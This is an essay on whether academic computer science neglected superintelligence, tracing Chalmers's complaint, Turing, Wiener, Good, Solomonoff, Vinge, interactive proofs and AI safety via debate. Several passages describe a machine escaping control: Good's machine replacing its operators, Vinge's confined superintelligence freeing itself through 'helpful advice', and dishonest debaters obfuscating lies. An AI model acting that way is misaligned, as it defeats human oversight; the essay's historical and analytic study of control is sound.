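# Has computer science engaged with superhuman intelligence? The record of academic neglect and its causes

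## The question and the terms it uses

Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Founders of computer science were writing about such machines by the early 1950s, and some people have since complained that universities let the subject drop. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) made that complaint in *The Singularity*, a long article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* on the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still. Chalmers wrote that one might expect academic philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers to find this idea of great interest, but that "in practice, this has not been the case."

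Chalmers wrote that the statistician I. J. Good had set out the idea in a 1965 article, which few of Good's contemporaries appreciated. He said later discussion took place mostly outside universities, on internet forums, in popular books, and at workshops run by the Singularity Institute, an independent organisation. Chalmers guessed that the idea's speculative flavour had put academics off. Uziel Awret, who edited the journal's symposium on Chalmers's paper, quoted this passage in full in *Introduction* (Awret 2012) and called what it described "academic neglect". The computer scientist Marcus Hutter agreed, writing in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter 2012) that the ideas took many decades to move from science fiction to popular science magazines and finally to serious philosophers. Both were writing for the symposium, so neither independently confirms Chalmers's account.

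A footnote to Chalmers's sentence lists as exceptions two papers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998 and 2003), an article by the economist Robin Hanson in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* (2008), a book chapter by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (2005), and two books by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988 and 1998). It also mentions two symposia on superintelligent machines that Hofstadter organised, at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000, and some activities of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

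That makes six publications, two symposia and one institute in 45 years. The footnote is incomplete, and Chalmers did not claim otherwise. The same article's bibliography includes several works by people with a background in computing that the footnote leaves out: Ray Solomonoff's 1985 paper on the time scale of AI, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 paper on programs that rewrite themselves, Shane Legg's *Machine Superintelligence* (2008) and Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper on the drives that AI systems would tend to have. So Chalmers's remark is a well-placed observer's report, and testing it requires other evidence.

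### Narrow skill, general ability and the intelligence explosion

It also takes some care with words, because "superhuman" can describe a cheap calculator or a machine that outthinks the whole of science.

Narrow superhuman performance means doing better than any person at one bounded task. Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is a machine that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence has to be both broad and far better than people. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) puts these distinctions into a grid of generality and performance. Generality is either narrow or general. Performance runs from "No AI" through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults to "superhuman", where the system outperforms everyone. To earn a rating in the general column, a system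 has to reach that level on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is the top cell of the general column, and no system had reached it in 2023.

A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than any person, but Morris and colleagues put calculator software in the bottom row, under "No AI". Outperforming people at a task therefore does not show that a machine is intelligent, let alone superintelligent.

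Deep Blue is a harder case, because people had long treated chess as a test of intellect. In May 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 games to 2.5, a year after losing to him 4–2. It relied largely on brute force. *Deep Blue*, IBM's history of the project, gives its speed as 200 million chess positions per second. In March 2016 AlphaGo, from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, a leading player of the board game Go, 4–1. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) says this was a decade earlier than many had predicted. AlphaGo lost the fourth game after a brilliant move by Lee and a mistake of its own on the next move.

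Sources disagree about how to grade Deep Blue and AlphaGo. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) rates AlphaGo superhuman at Go and not competent at anything else. Morris and colleagues place both machines one step lower, at the 99th percentile, and reserve "superhuman" for later programs such as AlphaZero and Stockfish. The lower grade seems fairer, since both machines still lost games to the best human players. The difference matters little here because the two machines count as narrow under either grading.

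Frontier models at the end of 2026 are much harder to classify. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, helped solve a problem that had defeated specialists for decades, but with the standard test setup it still struggles with puzzles that people can solve. The problem was to find a deterministic linear-time algorithm for connecting a network using the links with the lowest total weight. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted one that month and credited its main ideas to the model, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The puzzles are in ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning test. The model scored 100% on it with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*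 (November 2026). Humans could solve every environment in the test when it launched, as the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026).

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) refers to this unevenness when it describes current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) The paper concludes that the first human-level AI will already be superhuman at many tasks. Human-level AI has to meet a minimum across the board, so its best abilities could be far above that minimum by the time its weakest ones reach it.

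Definitions differ a good deal on how far above people a superintelligence has to be. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), one of the papers in Chalmers's footnote, Bostrom requires an intellect that far outdoes the best human brains in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. He rules out companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects and are worse than one person at many tasks. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. Chalmers suggests a gap at least as large as the one between a mouse and the most intelligent human. Genewein and colleagues compare superintelligence with groups instead. Their superintelligence reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology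 of 2010, and works perhaps ten times faster.

A machine could satisfy Bostrom's definition and fail the test of Genewein and colleagues. That is a real difficulty today, but it matters less for the historical question, because no twentieth-century machine came close to any of the three standards, and a researcher who wrote about one of them was writing about the same remote prospect.

The intelligence explosion is a claim about how superintelligence might arrive. In Chalmers's version of the argument, there will first be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, which people will then extend into a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Because intelligence helps in designing machines, that machine will design a better one than its designers could, its successor will do the same, and the series will end far above human level. The argument depends most on this last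 step, which assumes that gains in intelligence keep bringing gains in the ability to design.

A related argument concerns speed. Suppose a machine needs two years of its own working time to design a successor that runs twice as fast. The first generation takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the total approaches a limit:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

There would be infinitely many generations of machines within four years. Chalmers grants that physics forbids this, but says the process might still raise speed and intelligence far beyond the human range fairly quickly. The speed explosion and the intelligence explosion are logically independent, because either speed or intelligence could increase without the other.

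Writers often call all of this "the singularity", and Chalmers separates three uses of that word. In the loose sense, it means technological change so rapid that its consequences are unpredictable. In the strict sense, it means speed and intelligence going to infinity. Chalmers uses it for Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not speed and intelligence go to infinity. Read literally, the famous sentence about academic indifference is therefore about the intelligence explosion. Someone who studied superintelligent machines but expected them to arrive slowly would be evidence against the broader claim that academics ignored superintelligence, but not against that sentence.

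### Three degrees of engagement

"Engaged" is as slippery as "superhuman". A field can engage with an idea in at least three degrees, and they need different proof.

The lightest form of engagement is a passing mention in print, which a single dated text is enough to establish. In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technological progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. But anyone who searches a large literature with hindsight will find some passing mentions, and a striking quotation from a famous person shows only that the idea was around at the time.

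Sustained research is a continuing line of technical work. The evidence for it is a series of publications over years in which later ones use the definitions or results of earlier ones, preferably with more than one group involved. Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, AIXI, meets this standard. It dates from the early 2000s, Legg and Hutter built a formal measure of intelligence in the same framework in 2007, and Genewein and colleagues still used both in 2026 to describe the upper limit of machine intelligence. Chalmers's own footnote contains a weaker example. Bostrom needed a figure for the brain's processing power to estimate when computers would match it. Counting neurons, synapses and signals gave about 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, and for his low estimate he took Moravec's figure of about 10<sup>14</sup>, which was scaled up from the human retina. One of the footnote's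 exceptions was therefore using another's result, as researchers normally do, but two authors are too few to count as a field.

Institutional support means posts, grants, courses and conference tracks. It leaves evidence in job advertisements, budgets, syllabuses and conference programmes. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) describes two tracks on the technological singularity at the European Conference for Computing and Philosophy, one in Barcelona in 2009 and one in Munich in 2010. A track is a much smaller form of support than a permanent post, because it lasts a few days and costs its host little, while a post commits a department for decades and gives graduate students reason to think they can make a career of the subject.

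The degrees of engagement do not always occur in order or in the same place. By 2010 Oxford had an institute, directed by a philosopher, whose activities included superintelligence. That is institutional support, but we can infer little from it about computer science departments.

### Two senses of neglect

Chalmers makes two claims in his paragraph. The first is that academics showed little interest, meaning that little work was done. The second is that they did less than the subject deserved. He calls the academic resistance "a shame" because the idea is so plainly important. People usually have this second claim in mind when they accuse academics of neglect.

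Whether little work was done can be settled by counting, at least in principle. The answer depends on what "little" is compared with (all of computer science, all of AI, or other speculative subjects) and on whether a paper from a company laboratory counts as academic. *From AGI to ASI*, for example, was written mostly by people who work at Google DeepMind. Reasonable people can make these choices differently and get different totals, but once they agree on the choices, they should be able to agree on the numbers.

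Whether superintelligence deserved more academic attention is a different kind of question. The value of studying it in a given year depends roughly on how likely it was to arrive, how much its arrival would matter, and how much difference research in that year could have made. These factors multiply, so if any of them was close to zero, a small literature was not a failing.

Chalmers argues mainly from the stakes. An intelligence explosion could bring cures for all known diseases or an end to the human race, so even a small chance of one makes it worth thinking about. He put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at over one-half, though he would have been surprised to see it within three decades. He is more tentative about the value of doing the research early. He recommends thinking about what forms a singularity might take and whether people can influence the outcome, and he says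 that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. A sceptic could accept both points and conclude that a computer scientist in 1975 or 1995 had nothing useful to work with. Chalmers could reply that finding out whether anything is possible is itself work, and that hardly anyone had tried.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Early writings can show that someone had the idea by a certain date, but not that colleagues read them or cared. A mathematical theorem about a weak checker and an all-powerful prover may apply to a superintelligent machine even if its author never thought about such machines, so it is evidence of relevant work but poor evidence of interest in the subject.

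Records of what professional bodies did, such as panels, statements and conference programmes, have firm dates and show what a field's leaders thought was worth some time. They may be very little evidence of what ordinary members thought.

Counting papers is the natural way to test whether little work was done, and counts can show a trend, but they depend heavily on the search terms. A search for "superhuman" brings in chess programs, and a search for "superintelligence" misses work that uses Good's phrase "ultraintelligent machines" instead. Citation counts also don't separate computer scientists from philosophers, or a chapter-length reply from a mention in a list. In August 2026 the database SciVal credited Chalmers's *The Singularity* with 427 citations, which shows that the paper was not ignored, but not how much computer scientists engaged with it.

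Surveys record what researchers believe, which is weak evidence of what they work on, because a researcher can think superintelligence is likely without ever working on it. But surveys can also show how important researchers think the problem is and whether they think it deserves more effort, which a count of papers cannot. These answers still come from the same people who may have neglected the problem.

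## What early computer scientists wrote, 1950 to 1993

In 1951, Alan Turing told listeners of the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society* that thinking machines would probably overtake people and then take control. Most of his talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing 1951), was about a more modest claim, that a machine could learn. The machine would keep a list of everything it had said, heard and played, and look up how similar choices had turned out. A schoolmaster who did not know how it worked would teach it, using one key to signal pleasure and another to signal pain.

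Turing considered the consequences of success only in the last paragraph. Once machine thinking had started, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage people should therefore expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Turing wrote clearly about superintelligence here, but only in passing. He did not say why the machines would want control, or how they would keep improving.

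Turing was serious about this concern and raised it more than once. The AI researcher Yorick Wilks quotes another of his warnings, from 1951, in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks 2019). Turing wrote that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, and that even if people kept it subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments, they should feel "greatly humbled" as a species.

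John von Neumann had already described a way for machines to keep improving, though without mentioning intelligence. In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, he said that automata below a critical size can build only simpler automata, but that each one above that size could build others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". Luke Muehlhauser collected this passage and many others in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas about catastrophic risk from AI.

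### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, brought the problem of control to a much larger scientific readership when the journal *Science* published his *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in May 1960 (Wiener 1960). He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". His best example was a checkers (draughts) program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice.

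Wiener worried mainly about speed, because a person may not understand what a machine is doing until it has finished, when it is too late to stop it. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games could similarly win on points while the nation perished. He concluded that people should check, before they start such a machine, that its purpose is the one "which we really desire".

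None of these examples requires a superintelligence, and Wiener expected the brain to remain better than any machine at some level "for a long time at least". His article is good evidence that a leading scientist cared about what is now called AI safety, but weaker evidence of interest in machines far above the human level. His comparison with slavery comes closest to showing such interest, because the problem it describes gets worse as the machine becomes more intelligent. Wiener wrote that an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

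Arthur Samuel, who had written a checkers program that learned to outplay him, answered in *Science* that September with *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation—A Refutation* (Samuel 1960). He argued that "a machine is not a genie", that it has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

Samuel's point is a fair reply to anyone who thinks machines will spontaneously come to hate us. It is a much weaker reply to the bottle factory example, where the problem is that the machine does exactly what its owner specified. Samuel did allow for "subsidiary intentions" derived from the original ones, and Wiener expected the surprises to come from these. The two men could have agreed about how Samuel's checkers program worked and still disagreed about whether Samuel could foresee what it would do.

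Many people shared Samuel's view at the time. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* (1964), Gilbert Burck told readers of *Fortune* that a computer's conclusions follow logically from the data and program fed into it. I. J. Good had already complained about hearing this at every symposium. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good 1962), he wrote that the cliché was wearing thin now that programs were finding proofs their programmers would not have thought of.

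### Good's intelligence explosion

Good had been the chief statistician in Turing's wartime codebreaking team. He gave an early version of his argument in June 1959 in a lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good 1959). He said that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought this might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

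Good's 1962 essay describes a route to superhuman machine intelligence. He thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would then probably produce one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and a small percentage more would produce one with that of the baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978, and wanted the United Nations to control the result.

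The famous version is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1965). Good starts by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is about as demanding as Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities, so the machine must be a better designer than any human, and Good concludes that it could design better machines. This does not necessarily follow. If a thousand engineers built the first ultraintelligent machine, it might be a better designer than each of them but a worse one than all of them together. Good's 1962 essay partly answers this objection by pointing out that machines could link up and act as one, while human committees have to communicate by speech, which is slow.

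Good says an intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" occur. That is too strong, because he does not show that each generation of machines would improve on the last by enough to keep the process going. He was more careful in 1962, when he defined "explosive" as far faster than anything that had occurred before in any science. He also discussed a possible ceiling on machine intelligence, though he thought the odds were against one.

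Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is odd because people would be relying on the machine for the method of controlling it, so it would have to be cooperative before they had the method. Writers who quote the passage almost always drop the condition, according to Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We Ever Invent*. Good was recommending the project as well as warning about it, but these writers also tend to leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which he says that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

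Right after his condition about docility, Good calls it "curious" that the point "is made so seldom outside of science fiction". The claim of neglect therefore dates back to at least 1965. Muehlhauser's timeline gives it some support. Of its 13 dated entries from 1863 to 1993, four are based wholly or partly on fiction, and three more are Good's own work. But Muehlhauser acknowledges that the timeline is incomplete, and he was looking for new ideas about risk, not for everyone who discussed the subject.

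Good's paper is mostly about communication, meaning, recall and the organisation of the brain. According to its table of contents, these topics take up about 41 of the 52 pages before the references, while ultraintelligent machines and their value take up four. Good thought that people needed to understand the brain better before they could design such a machine. He therefore modified the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory of cell assemblies, groups of neurons that work together, and expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry. He considered it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

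Five years later, Good returned to the dangers in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good 1970), published in an environmental studies journal. Some people had suggested keeping a hand on the power switch. He replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He proposed an association to deal with the dangers, and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

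Good returned to superintelligence repeatedly over more than 20 years, but this did not amount to a sustained research field, because it was mostly Good himself who built on his work.

### Minsky and Solomonoff

Marvin Minsky, a professor at MIT, was one of the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave the field of AI its name. In brief remarks from the 1960s, he wrote that it was unreasonable to think machines could become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop". He said people might not always be able to compete with such machines, and left open "whether or not we could retain some sort of control". The essay *The Mind of the Machine* quotes these remarks and adds that few, if any, studies of the social impact of computers had yet addressed the issue.

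Ray Solomonoff, who spent the whole summer of 1956 at Dartmouth, was the first of these writers to describe the intelligence explosion with equations. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff 1985) sets out a series of milestones, starting with the Dartmouth workshop. Later milestones include, in order, a general theory of problem solving, a machine that can usefully work on improving itself, and a machine with roughly human ability in fields such as mathematics and science. The last two are a machine that matches the whole computer science community and one that exceeds it many times over.

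The equations cover the last stage. Let *c* be the size of the research community, human and artificial, with the human community counting as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1, and let *R* be the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

According to the first equation, money buys artificial researchers, and buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. According to the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set *A* at (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that the human community alone would halve the cost every four years. Together the equations give

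d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*.

The squared term makes this an explosion, because a quantity that grows in proportion to the square of its size reaches infinity in a finite time, whereas one that grows in proportion to its size never does.

In 1985, Solomonoff estimated that hardware equal to one human brain cost $10 million. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would cost $100 billion then, but about $100 million after 40 years of falling prices. If $10 million is spent each year from that point, *R* is 0.1 and the community's size, *c*, reaches infinity about 11 years later, around 2036. The community first doubles in about 5.3 years, then in 2.8, 1.4, 0.7, and so on.

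Chalmers's series of 2, 1, ½ … years is a tidier version of the same idea but is not in Solomonoff's paper. Solomonoff did say that the time it takes for cost to halve would fall from four years to two once artificial researchers matched the human community.

Solomonoff recognised that physical limits rule out the infinity. He took it as a sign that the equations break down near that point, and claimed only that a growth factor of at least 100 was very likely. Most arguments from ultimate physical limits do not refute that smaller claim. In his model the community reaches 100 times its original size about six weeks before the infinity, so a limit that applies only beyond that size would affect only those last six weeks. Delays in building hardware would affect the model earlier, because by the fourth doubling people and machines have less than nine months to double everything built so far.

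The second equation matters much more. If the cost of computing kept halving every four years however many researchers worked on it, the community would take about 30 years to grow a hundredfold, instead of 11. The actual time could easily fall between the two, since doubling the number of researchers may not double the rate of progress, especially once they have used up the easier ideas. Solomonoff himself said that continued exponential falls in cost had depended on radically new technologies, and that for those not yet discovered "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

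Solomonoff also assumed in his model that the necessary software already existed. He thought the general theory of problem solving might take anywhere from 1 to 50 years, and complained that too few people were working on it. His equations therefore describe what might happen after the hardest research is done. Still, a reader could have changed an assumption in them and calculated the difference, which wasn't possible with Turing's last paragraph.

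### Moravec and Vinge

By the late 1980s some writers were discussing what people should do about the prospect of superhuman machines. Hans Moravec granted in his book *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines threaten human existence, since even machines only as clever as people would have enormous competitive advantages. He still favoured building them. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he argues that an asteroid, a virus or some other disaster will eventually strike, and that a bigger and more competent culture has a better chance of surviving it.

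His argument depends on whether the aim is for human beings or only our culture to survive. If machines displace people and then deflect the asteroid, our culture may survive in some sense without us. Someone who cares mainly about human beings would need a further reason to think the machines would protect people.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within 30 years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can try things out in their heads instead of in the world. Vinge thought that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would bring a change as radical as the one that separates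 people from the lower animals.

He also argued that confining a superintelligence would not work. If you were locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, one minute for them would be nearly two years for you, so you would have plenty of time to devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. This argument goes further than Good's about the power switch, because it applies even if the machine can only talk. It assumes that the masters act on the advice. They could refuse, but then they would have little reason to keep the machine running.

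### Did the pioneers stop at human level?

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014) says that the pioneers of AI believed human-level machines were imminent but "mostly did not contemplate the possibility of greater-than-human AI". Bostrom suggests that imagining machines as intelligent as people had exhausted their "speculation muscle". He adds that they gave "no lip service—let alone serious thought" to safety or ethical concerns about creating artificial minds.

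Whether Bostrom is right depends largely on who counts as a pioneer. If the pioneers include everyone who helped found the study of thinking machines, then Turing, Wiener and Good all belong, and the exceptions look rather prominent. If they are only the ten scientists Bostrom describes at Dartmouth, Minsky and Solomonoff are clear exceptions, but two out of ten is compatible with "mostly". Showing that Bostrom is right would still require a search through the writings of the other eight, and even finding nothing there would not prove that the thought had never occurred to them.

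Bostrom's remark about lip service is harder to defend alone, because Minsky explicitly raised the question of control and Wiener devoted most of an article in *Science* to it. But Bostrom introduces the remark by saying that the pioneers "for the most part" did not consider the risks, and this qualification makes the remark more reasonable.

Early work on self-improvement is also a problem for Bostrom's suggestion that imagining human-level machines had exhausted AI researchers' capacity to speculate further. The Dartmouth proposal, which Bostrom quotes, included finding out how to make machines "improve themselves". Solomonoff reports that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried and failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko did well in several areas but could not devise good heuristics for itself. So some AI researchers were working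 on the mechanism behind Good's intelligence explosion while writing little about where it might lead. They may have failed to imagine the consequences, or they may have seen little reason to worry about runaway self-improvement when a program could not improve itself at all.

### What came of these texts

Turing's lecture was unlikely to start a research programme because the text was hard to find. It was still scarce in 1996, when the journal *Philosophia Mathematica* printed it in a feature for documents not easily available elsewhere. Wiener had readers immediately, but his best-known critic, Samuel, was still unpersuaded in 1981. In comments on Wiener's work that March, Samuel (1981) accused him of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". Samuel now thought that computers would soon take over many tasks once reserved for people, but he still regarded Wiener's fears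 as largely unjustified. Decades after Wiener's article came out, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong wrote in *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* that they were struck by how closely it matched that community's own discussions of AI risk.

Later writers took up Good's phrases more than his proposals. In 1974, Julius Lukasiewicz reworked the opening sentence of Good's 1965 paper, adding that the ultraintelligent machine might instead take over and make the human race redundant. But Muehlhauser's timeline contains no sign of the association Good wanted, or of the thorough discussion he had hoped to see by 1980.

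Solomonoff founded a line of research with algorithmic probability, a general method of predicting how a sequence will continue, which he invented in 1960. Its theorems are central to algorithmic information theory, as his widow writes in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (Grace Solomonoff, 2026), and Hutter later based AIXI on algorithmic probability. Solomonoff's 1985 equations appeared in a management journal and had no comparable following. The philosopher Bostrom used Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power in a paper ten years after Moravec made it.

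Vinge reached the most people. Bostrom credits Vinge's essay with starting the popularisation of the singularity, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil and others continued. Much of the detailed argument in the 1990s took place on the extropians mailing list, launched in 1991, where hundreds of discussions produced ideas that Bostrom and others later developed in public. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early archive private, so computer scientists could not read it without joining.

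## Mathematical work on machines more capable than their users

In 1985, the year Solomonoff published his equations, theoretical computer scientists worked out how a weak computer could check the claims of an untrusted and immensely more powerful one. Their idea, the interactive proof, grew into a large branch of the field. This sustained research is the best evidence against the claim that computer science neglected machines far more capable than people. It is harder to say whether it counts as research on superintelligence, because its inventors had a different purpose.

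### The untrusted prover

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) describes a conversation between a prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier. The verifier can toss coins but has to finish in polynomial time, so its running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the claim being proved. If the claim is true, an honest prover must be able to convince the verifier almost every time. If it is false, no prover may succeed with more than a tiny probability, whatever its strategy, so the verifier has to trust only the randomness of its own coin tosses.

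László Babai independently invented a similar system and called the two parties Arthur and Merlin. His *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* (1990) describes Merlin as an "infinitely intelligent but never trusted magician". In the paper's story, King Arthur wants to marry 150 knights to 150 ladies so that every couple like each other. Merlin sees at once that no arrangement works, but there are far too many for Arthur to check. So Merlin points to 79 knights who between them like only 78 ladies. Merlin needed magic to find that group, but Arthur can check it with a little help from the court astronomer.

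Conversation helps with the many true claims that have no known short proof of this kind. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of the pairs, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A four-point path and a four-point star both have three lines, but they are not isomorphic, because one point of the star touches all three lines and no point of the path does. If two graphs have thousands of points, Arthur may find no such difference, so Merlin needs another way to convince him that they are not isomorphic.

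*Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) gives a simple method for Merlin to convince Arthur that two graphs are not isomorphic. Arthur secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the graphs, shuffles its labels and shows Merlin the result. Merlin has to say which graph it came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, the shuffled copy matches only one of them, and Merlin can always tell which. If they are isomorphic, the copy could equally well have come from either, so a cheating Merlin has to guess and survives the round with probability 1/2. His chance of surviving 20 rounds is 1/2<sup>20</sup>, or one in 1,048,576.

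More intelligence would not improve Merlin's odds, because the shuffled graph contains no trace of the coin toss. The method is therefore unusually strong protection against a superior mind, but it depends on Arthur keeping the toss secret. If Merlin learned the result by other means, he would win every round.

### How far the method reaches

For several years most theorists expected little more from interaction. Babai thought it plausible that interactive proofs could not even handle every claim that a puzzle has no solution. In December 1989, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan announced by email a protocol for the permanent, a sum computed from a square table of numbers that takes far too long to work out when the table is large.

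Their protocol forces a lying Merlin to keep lying about smaller and smaller tables. The permanent of a table with *n* rows is a weighted sum of the permanents of *n* smaller tables, so if Merlin misstates the first, he must misstate at least one of the others. Arthur doesn't know which, so he merges the claims two at a time. He treats two of the tables as points in space, draws a line through them, and asks Merlin for the polynomial that gives the permanent everywhere along that line. If either claim was false, so is the polynomial. A false polynomial of degree *n* can agree with the true one at no more than *n* points, so when Arthur picks one of *N* points at random, Merlin's claim there is true with probability at most *n*/*N*. Arthur continues until the table has a single entry and he can check the claim himself. Babai puts Merlin's total chance of going undetected below *n*³/*N*, which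 is one in a million for a table with ten rows and a billion points to choose from.

Adi Shamir soon extended the result to all of PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. Babai, Fortnow and Lund credit the theorem, IP = PSPACE, to the combined work of all five. IP is the class of questions that interactive proofs can settle, so the theorem also means that a prover that can do more than PSPACE computations cannot settle any more questions for a single verifier of this kind.

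This work was central to theoretical computer science, and two of the founding papers shared one of the field's leading awards, ACM SIGACT's Gödel Prize, in 1993. But Goldwasser and colleagues wrote that they were mainly motivated by cryptography, where one party (the prover) has to convince another without revealing secrets. They gave the prover unlimited power so that the guarantee would hold against any possible cheating.

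An all-powerful prover is also an unusual kind of superintelligence, because it can only send messages and the verifier only runs a fixed check on them. The guarantee covers any message a hostile machine might send within the protocol, which is more than most arguments about AI safety can offer. It doesn't cover a machine that copies itself to another computer or appeals to the verifier's sympathies. The guarantee would help the jailers in Vinge's story only if they could express "this advice is safe" as a mathematical claim.

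### Debate between AI systems

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) used the same mathematics in *AI safety via debate* to propose a way of supervising AI, and they wrote about agents "exponentially smarter than the judge". In their game, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information. They compare this to Go, where a novice can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero is good, but can watch two copies of AlphaZero play on from that position and see who wins.

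A debate can reduce a huge question to one that a judge can check. Suppose Alice says that there are 19 primes up to 64, when there are 18. She also has to say how many are in each half. The true figures are 11 and 7, so to reach 19 she must misstate at least one of them. Bob points to a half she misstated, and Alice has to split that one too. After six splits they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test. For primes up to 2<sup>100</sup>, a number with 31 digits, 100 splits are enough. With a suitable judge and perfect play, a debate can settle any question in PSPACE.

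Irving and colleagues warned that these arguments are "analogies only". The proposal depends on their claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they said that whether this is true is an empirical question. They ran one small experiment, in which two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple image classifier. When the classifier saw six pixels, the contest raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

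The theorem IP = PSPACE needs only one prover, but Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) explain in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* why they use two debaters. The theorem fails once a computation can consult a black box, such as a person's opinion, because the proof works by turning a program into polynomials, and an opinion can't be converted that way. Having two models compete avoids this problem. One writes out its reasoning, the other points to a step it considers false, and a person judges that step. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the reasoning is, so checking a 1,000-page contract takes no more of them than checking a short one. The method is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater also needs only a reasonable amount of computing, whereas the 2018 theory assumed unlimited computing power. But the model must be able to write out an argument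 that a sufficiently patient person could check in full.

Skipping most of that writing allows a kind of cheating that the AI researcher Beth Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into sub-claims so hard that neither side can find the false one, even if both know it is there. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having Bob, the second debater, assign a probability to each sub-claim. Alice then has to show where he is wrong. If neither can locate the flaw, Bob wins, so Alice gains nothing by hiding it. However, Alice can also lose with a correct argument if small changes in the probabilities would overturn it. Three researchers found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper, then joined as authors.

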